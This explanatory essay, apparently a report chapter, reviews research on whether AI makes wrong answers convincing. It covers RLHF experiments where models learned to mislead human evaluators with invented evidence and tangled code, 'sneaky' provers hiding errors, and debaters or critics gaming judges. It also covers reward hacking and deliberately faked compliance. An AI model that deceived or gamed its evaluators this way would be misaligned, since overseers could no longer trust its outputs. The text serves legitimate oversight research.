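No experiment can show whether the discovery is new, because the evidence consists of dated documents. Anthropic concedes that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that the company claims to be first to recognise the repeats and a partner protein. Mestre says his group had identified these more than a year earlier. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field already knew about the systems. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 that included the enzymes, but if the filing lists only the enzymes, it doesn't contradict Anthropic's narrower claim.

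Both sides could be right. Anthropic said it knew of no previously *published* work on the system, and Mestre's work was unpublished, so the finding could be new to the scientific literature but already known to specialists. A single earlier document can disprove a claim of novelty, but an AI can't confirm one by searching, however many papers it reads, because it can't find manuscripts that haven't been released.

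Anthropic holds most of the evidence on whether the AI made the discovery. Yoon and colleagues report that transcripts of Claude's sessions show it examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They connect this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But a transcript covers only the session, so it can't show what the model learned in training or why the scientists chose this family of enzymes.

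Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work, and Mestre told CNN that he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that people supplied more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from and did not describe their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

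Outsiders could test Mestre's explanation if they had the prompts and access to the model. They could repeat the search many times with different example enzymes and vaguer instructions, and count how often the agents picked out ART. If the agents found it regardless of the starting point, human direction would look less important. They could also test for leaked information by using a model whose training ended before Mestre first mentioned the enzymes to Claude. If that model found ART too, this would show that it didn't need his work, but a failure would be harder to interpret because an older model might be less capable.

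## Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Kosmos and the agents that wrote NeurIPS papers overstated some of their findings, as human researchers also do. But developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people like. If people like convincing answers, this training may also make the systems' mistakes more convincing. Researchers have tested this on human evaluators, and they have also tried training systems to produce work that is easier to check.

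### How approval becomes a reward

Training on human approval, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people rating an AI system's answers or choosing the better of two. Ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The AI system then writes many more answers, most of which nobody reads. The reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

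If raters overlook a kind of mistake, the reward model learns to overlook it too. Suppose the reward model gives right answers an average score of 0.9, clumsy wrong answers 0.3, wrong answers with a confident explanation 0.7, and "I don't know" 0.2. On a question the system can answer, the right answer scores highest. On a question it can't answer, a wrong answer with a confident explanation scores more than three times as high as "I don't know". The same training can therefore make a system more accurate on some questions and more misleading on others, without any intention to deceive. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that a flawed reward can make a system adopt a persuasive style suddenly rather than gradually.

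In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group to mark errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

They then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful count on a sample. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and claimed less. The crowdworkers, however, thought the cautious texts contained more errors.

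Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though good answers may strike people as more assertive. Llama 2, trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with similar scores. The models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Testing people before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF, using two tasks with known right answers.

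In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage but hardly had time to read it. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test (34 on average).

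For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

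| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

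Training barely increased how often the answers were right. *The Policy Cliff* reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. In one of the reading experiments, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't come from a change in which questions it failed.

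The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But after training, the model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate parts. These were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests, and some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the mistake was easier to find in the untrained model's program because it was clearly organised. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but after training the invented evidence was more relevant and the arguments no longer contained contradictions.

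The researchers examined the model's internals using a method that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On their own model, the method did little better than guessing.

They also repeated the training with an accurate reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed all the official tests. Correctness improved, and on a sample of 160 questions the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. In the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

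### Stories cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work. When they reran the reading experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The reason was in the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model being trained. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, but training could still make the argument sound more plausible.

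Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering, but only for the Chatbot Arena reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. But their paper doesn't mention the missing information and presents the training as standard practice. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would let it read the story. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about how ordinary training affects a chatbot. They are better evidence about what happens when the truth is available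 to neither the model nor the process that rewards it. That is closer to the concern about research on questions nobody knows how to settle.

Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge the repaired model's answers, so their critique does not establish whether people found its wrong answers more convincing. After their changes, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and these could have become more convincing. Even then, evaluators might accept fewer wrong answers overall. If the false acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, evaluators would accept about 20 wrong answers for every 100 answers they judged, compared with about 24 before.

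The programming result has held up better. The model usually saw the whole problem, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code. However, the experiment had only ten evaluators, and the increase in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It also rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, so it shows the danger of training on an incomplete check more directly than the danger of training on human approval.

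Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid raters. They question how strong the effect is in standard training.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested somewhat newer models and found no clear effect, but it measured a different behavior, "faked" compliance, in which a model answers a dangerous request with something that looks harmful but is deliberately wrong. It compared versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models trained only on example answers with versions also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The versions trained on pairs faked compliance slightly less often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The comparison covered only six models, so it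 could have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about whether people notice a model's honest mistakes.

### Rewarding only the right answer

Developers can avoid ratings when a program can check the answer. The program compares the final answer with a key, runs a set of tests or passes a proof to a proof assistant, and the reward depends on the result. A wrong answer then earns nothing, however well the system defends it, but the system also gets no extra reward for explaining a right answer well.

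In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, most of its solutions were unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

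They gave these solutions to human raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. The raters were slower and less accurate than with solutions from the model before this training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, says the raters made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where they most needed to notice mistakes. Forty-five seconds is little time to check a long solution, and raters with ten minutes might have done better.

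So a reward for right answers removes the incentive to bluff but does nothing to keep the work easy to follow. It also doesn't penalize mistakes that the check misses. A system gets full reward for reaching the right number by bad reasoning, or for writing a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were both right and easy to check, so they trained models in a prover-verifier game. A strong model (the prover) writes solutions, and a much weaker one (the verifier) judges whether they are right. In the main experiments, training the verifier had taken about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover.

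Ideally, the game would produce a prover that is always right and a verifier that accepts all of that prover's solutions and rejects every wrong solution a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, an outcome is stable exactly when it meets these conditions, though real models only approximate them.

In each round, the verifier first learns from an answer key to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trains in two roles. It is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, but they must be right when it is told to be helpful and wrong when it is told to be sneaky. The next round trains a new verifier on examples that include the earlier tricks, so those tricks tend to stop working.

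The most successful version of the reward compared each solution's score with the average for the same problem. A helpful solution that scored 1.5 above the average earned 1.5 if it was right and −1.5 if it was wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs were reversed. Any solution that scored below average earned −1.

OpenAI gives an example of how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in that solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

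If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier could also have scored well by recognising the style instead of checking the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues think this spoiled another version of the reward, which put more weight on correctness and less on being convincing. In the version that worked, a small program could easily tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones in the first round, but did little better than chance by the last.

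The researchers also rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was right. This resembles ordinary training on approval, with a small model in place of human raters. The prover eventually learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Unlike the reward model in the reading experiment, this verifier had seen the whole problem, so missing information can't explain the result. Retraining the verifier on the failures generally made it harder to fool. In a small pilot study, however, human raters did not become significantly better at judging the solutions over the rounds.

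### What the raters could see

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 raters, excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The raters saw one solution at a time, whereas in debate a judge hears both sides. Over the rounds of training, the raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as those of the model it had started from, and more of them were right. The training used no human ratings, so learning to write clearly for a small model had also made the solutions clearer to people.

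In the pilot study, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge. The ten raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected this result. If it holds, the game also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so an evaluator who receives a clear solution would need to know which instructions the model had been given.

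The method also depends on the size of the verifier. When the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the training rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they say poor settings could also explain these failures.

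### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only on right answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game achieved about half the improvement that came from training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

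A tax that large can cancel the benefit. Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10% of the legible model's solutions and 20% of the other model's, whether they are right or wrong. Out of 1,000 problems, the legible model gets 400 wrong, and the evaluator accepts 540 of its right solutions and 40 of its wrong ones. The other model gets only 200 wrong, and the evaluator accepts 640 right solutions and 40 wrong ones. On these assumptions, the other model is more useful. If the evaluator misjudged 30% of the other model's solutions, it would accept 560 right ones and 60 wrong ones, 20 more of each than from the legible model. The legible model would then be the better choice if accepting a wrong solution did more harm than accepting an extra right one did good. If the evaluator misjudged more than 32.5%, it would accept more right solutions and fewer wrong ones from the legible model.

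Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem by any method and another turn the result into a clear solution. They also worried that pressure to make a model's own working readable might teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee tested the two-model approach in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness, left it unchanged, and then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier while keeping the final answer. A "sneaky" translator, which had access to the right answer, argued for wrong ones.

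The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, up from 9.6% before training. Accuracy after translation was 56.9%, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same base model reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have exaggerated the loss in accuracy.

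They did not test the translations on people. They observe that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but this could reflect polish as well as legibility. The solver was wrong about 43% of the time, and the translator was meant to keep its answer even then. A test on people would have to show that they reject the tidy versions of those wrong answers. The models were also small and old (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a verifier with 1.5 billion), and the problems were again school maths.

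A translated solution does not have to describe how the solver reached its answer. This may not matter for a maths problem, but it would matter to an evaluator who wanted to know why a bank's system had refused a loan.

### What decides the direction

Training makes wrong answers more convincing when the reward doesn't penalize the mistakes that the evaluator misses, but it can make them easier to catch when the reward does penalize those mistakes. An answer key exposes errors that a rater with 45 seconds would miss, and a full set of tests exposes bugs that a student would miss with only three. A reward model trained only on the judgements of hurried raters can't be expected to do the same, because it learns their oversights along with their good judgement.

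A reward is not flawed just because it comes from people. In the reading task, people also supplied the right answers, with three to five evaluators working on each question without a time limit. Developers could therefore pay for fewer, more careful judgements, and let raters read the sources and run the programs. This would help where checking is possible but expensive, such as when it requires long software tests or rerunning an analysis.

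This training would help much less with questions that nobody can yet settle. A developer has no answer key for a philosophical thesis or a twenty-year forecast, so they cannot tell helpful arguments from sneaky ones when deciding which to reward. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a system trained on many subjects with known answers would also write checkable solutions in subjects without them, but they trained on only one subject and could not test this.

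## Whether a second AI helps a weaker evaluator

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make a model's own solutions easier to check. An evaluator could also ask a second AI to look for mistakes in an ordinary answer. A capable second AI might find mistakes that the evaluator would miss. But it might also miss them, or object to things that are right, so the evaluator would have reason to doubt both systems.

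### Finding a flaw and hiding one

Someone defending a false answer may have to make dozens of supporting claims, while an opponent only has to show that one is false. For this reason, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 to train AI systems through debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

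*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation, and the second objects to a step that uses a library (code written by somebody else). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The human judge then only has to check which version the company runs.

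Researchers have tested three arrangements. In critique, a second AI comments on the first one's answer. In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. In consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer, and the judge questions it. In most studies, the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for measuring what the opponent adds in debate. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case of training on human approval, because the consultant tries as hard to persuade when it is wrong as when it is right.

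*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites two studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws, one in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and one in code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The AI critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether checking gets easier or harder as models grow.

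An explanation from a single AI is riskier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations from a language model helped people check facts more efficiently, but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers.

### A debate over a story the judge cannot read

Suppose two debaters disagree about why Tomas, a fisherman in a short story, sold his boat, and the judge has not read the story. One argues that Tomas had become afraid of the sea, and quotes him telling the buyer, "I have had enough of the water." The other argues that he needed money for his brother's debts, and quotes the next sentence, "It was a good line, and the buyer believed it." The first debater replies that Tomas may have told the buyer the truth by accident. The judge asks whether Tomas ever goes to sea again, and the second debater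 quotes the last page, where Tomas joins the crew of another boat.

The judge can now reach a sensible verdict after reading three sentences of the story. With only the first debater, the judge could have asked the same question, but the debater could have answered with a passage about storms.

Michael and colleagues ran debates like this about science fiction stories. The software confirmed that each quotation was genuine, and the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge decided when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% added 0.17 points, enough to justify three more rounds but not four.

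Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers added consultancy partway through, after the judges had gained some practice, so practice is unlikely to explain the higher accuracy after debates.

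In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilled debaters to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But they found no difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

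### Missing information or missing ability

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which had been discouraging. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns on questions from the collection that Michael and colleagues later used, and the judges became no more accurate. Such short debates leave little room for a reply like the one about the buyer.

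In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues then used AI debaters that could read a text hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Persuasiveness may help the side with the true answer more, because a skilled debater can make a stronger case when the text supports it.

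Also in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate had less of an advantage over consultancy there, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

The most plausible explanation for these differences is that some judges lacked information while others lacked ability. Debaters can inform a judge who hasn't read the story about Tomas by quoting passages that anyone can understand. Quotations are less useful to a judge who can already see a whole mathematical argument but can't follow it. Two string theorists could quote equations to Carlsmith's casual online workers without making them able to judge which theorist is right. Debate could still help if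 the debaters narrowed their dispute to something the workers could check, such as the version of a library. The experiments also differed in their tasks, judges and rules, so Elasky and colleagues caution against comparing them directly.

### Facts that people already have opinions about

People usually already have an opinion about a public controversy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to act as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant and could cite reference sources. The judges gave an answer, asked questions over three rounds, and then answered again.

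Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and each participant judged only one case. The project involved 507 people. Based on the reported percentages, about 92 of them judged an ordinary debate and 80 judged a consultancy.

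| Experiment | Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, 448 sessions | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 448 sessions | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, about 92 people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, about 80 people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, judges improved after debates and did slightly worse after consultancies. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's lead over consultancy was about 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be chance. Debate also gave judges a better idea of how reliable their answers were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

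Accuracy changed little overall under consultancy because two large changes mostly offset each other. If we combine the results that Rahman and colleagues report separately, a consultant arguing for the right answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, while one arguing for the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%. Judges therefore accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time when a consultant defended it, but only 30% of the time in debates, where one side always defended it.

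Debate's lead in overall accuracy thus depends on how often the consultant is wrong. If the consultant were right 90% of the time and judges reacted to it the same way, they would be right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%), compared with 70% with debate. Always believing the consultant would do better, at 90%. Consultancy and debate are equally accurate when the consultant is right about 70% of the time. If an AI is right more often than that, the main reason to hold a debate is that accepting one of its wrong answers would do serious harm.

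The improvement in the newer experiment was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but a group that starts at 41% would tend to improve just by guessing again, because guessing between two answers gives 50% on average. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The researchers also wrote the right and wrong answers themselves, without having specialists verify them.

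Carro and colleagues got their best human result by combining several judges' verdicts. When they weighted each judge's vote by confidence, the group's accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Letting the judges discuss a debate with each other brought no further improvement.

### When one side uses tricks

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to rely on a first impression, contain logical fallacies, use professional jargon or be longer. On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit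 or an innocent suspect.

Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy that the rewriting had introduced, as it could in a real debate. They also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge and moved none the other way. The result therefore shows that people are open to these tricks, but not how often a trained debater would succeed with them.

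Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole difference, because there were only four stories and the order was fixed for each, so two of the stories may have been easier. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might make them more accurate, but nobody has tested this.

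### When the judge is also an AI

Human judges are too slow to supervise everything that AI systems produce, so developers would like a weaker, more trusted AI to do some of the judging. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model solved each problem and defended its solution, and another copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The comparison case had no critic. Neither model had to defend an assigned answer, so this was a fairer comparison than the usual form of consultancy.

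The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
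| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and its false rejection rate hardly changed. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can work through that case. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had objected, relying on the critic's word instead.

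Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic. They can't tell which condition matters more, because they had only five pairs and the three successful ones were also the most capable. They did find that the argument after the first critique added almost nothing. A single objection that the judge can check gives most of the benefit and takes less work than a full debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes another useful comparison, in which the judge reads two independent opinions. This separates the benefit of arguing from the benefit of a second opinion.

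Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on factual questions and got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Most of these judges probably knew the facts already, so debate could do little except confirm what they knew or persuade them otherwise. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best AI judges share most of their mistakes, so adding more judges doesn't necessarily help.

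### Training against a critic

Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted debate to improve the debaters as well as the verdicts. If a critic exposes bluffing during training, the model should learn to bluff less. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not change during training, and they used the answer key only to measure results.

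Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising even after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. In the other version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solutions. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and may train for too long.

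The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials its objections grew longer and it won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevented it from explaining complicated mistakes properly. They think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

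Developers can easily notice a critic that wins nearly every time, but one that wins slightly too often would be much harder to notice, especially on questions with no answer key.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

The case for debate assumes that an honest debater who knows an argument is wrong can find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how this can fail. In the *obfuscated arguments* problem, a dishonest debater splits a false argument into parts so that neither debater can tell which part is false.

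Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two huge primes. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false.

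Bob has to guess which range to dispute. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes ten more claims. After five rounds, Bob has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having picked the range with the factor every time. Otherwise the debate ends on a range that contains no factor, and the judge sees Alice proved right. Alice can win without knowing where the factor is. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also arose unplanned in Barnes's earlier experiments.

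One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. But this gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge only has to look at a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, called *prover-estimator debate*. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true, rather than having to find the false one, and Alice has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

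Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it. Bob's probability for that range was wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she divides the range again, he will be wrong by about one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so it is very small. Each round also compares Bob's probabilities with the one he gave for the larger claim, so he can't call the whole argument false while rating every part as almost certain. In the last round, a human judgement replaces his estimate.

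Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without much more computing effort than Alice, so a dishonest Alice gains little on average. An honest Alice who can answer every smaller question can win, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion only slightly.

A conclusion that rests on many separate studies can be stable. If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A long proof is usually unstable because every step has to be right. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the mistakes are related. Bob could therefore cast doubt on a correct proof by expressing a tiny doubt about each step.

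The method rejects a true claim if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument. It doesn't need stability to guard against false claims, so it wrongly rejects more true claims in order to wrongly accept fewer false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

The limit on Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. It also treats the human judgement in the last round as correct. If people are consistently wrong about a certain kind of claim, a dishonest debater could steer the argument towards claims of that kind.

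Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not trained real models under these rules either. The first version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found the mistake and fixed it.

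## Whether good writing and stated reasons are still evidence

Most people who get an answer from an AI will read it once and decide whether to believe it, based partly on how well it is written and partly on whether its reasons sound good. Goldman warned novices about smooth replies, but he thought they could still learn something from how an expert argues. That works only if writing well and giving good reasons is harder for someone who is wrong than for someone who is right, and AI may have removed that difficulty.

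### Why good writing used to help

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. Michael Spence explained in 1973 how employers can learn about applicants' ability from a qualification, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get. Clear writing could work the same way. A scientist who understands her result may need a week to write it up clearly, while a confused one may need months or never manage it.

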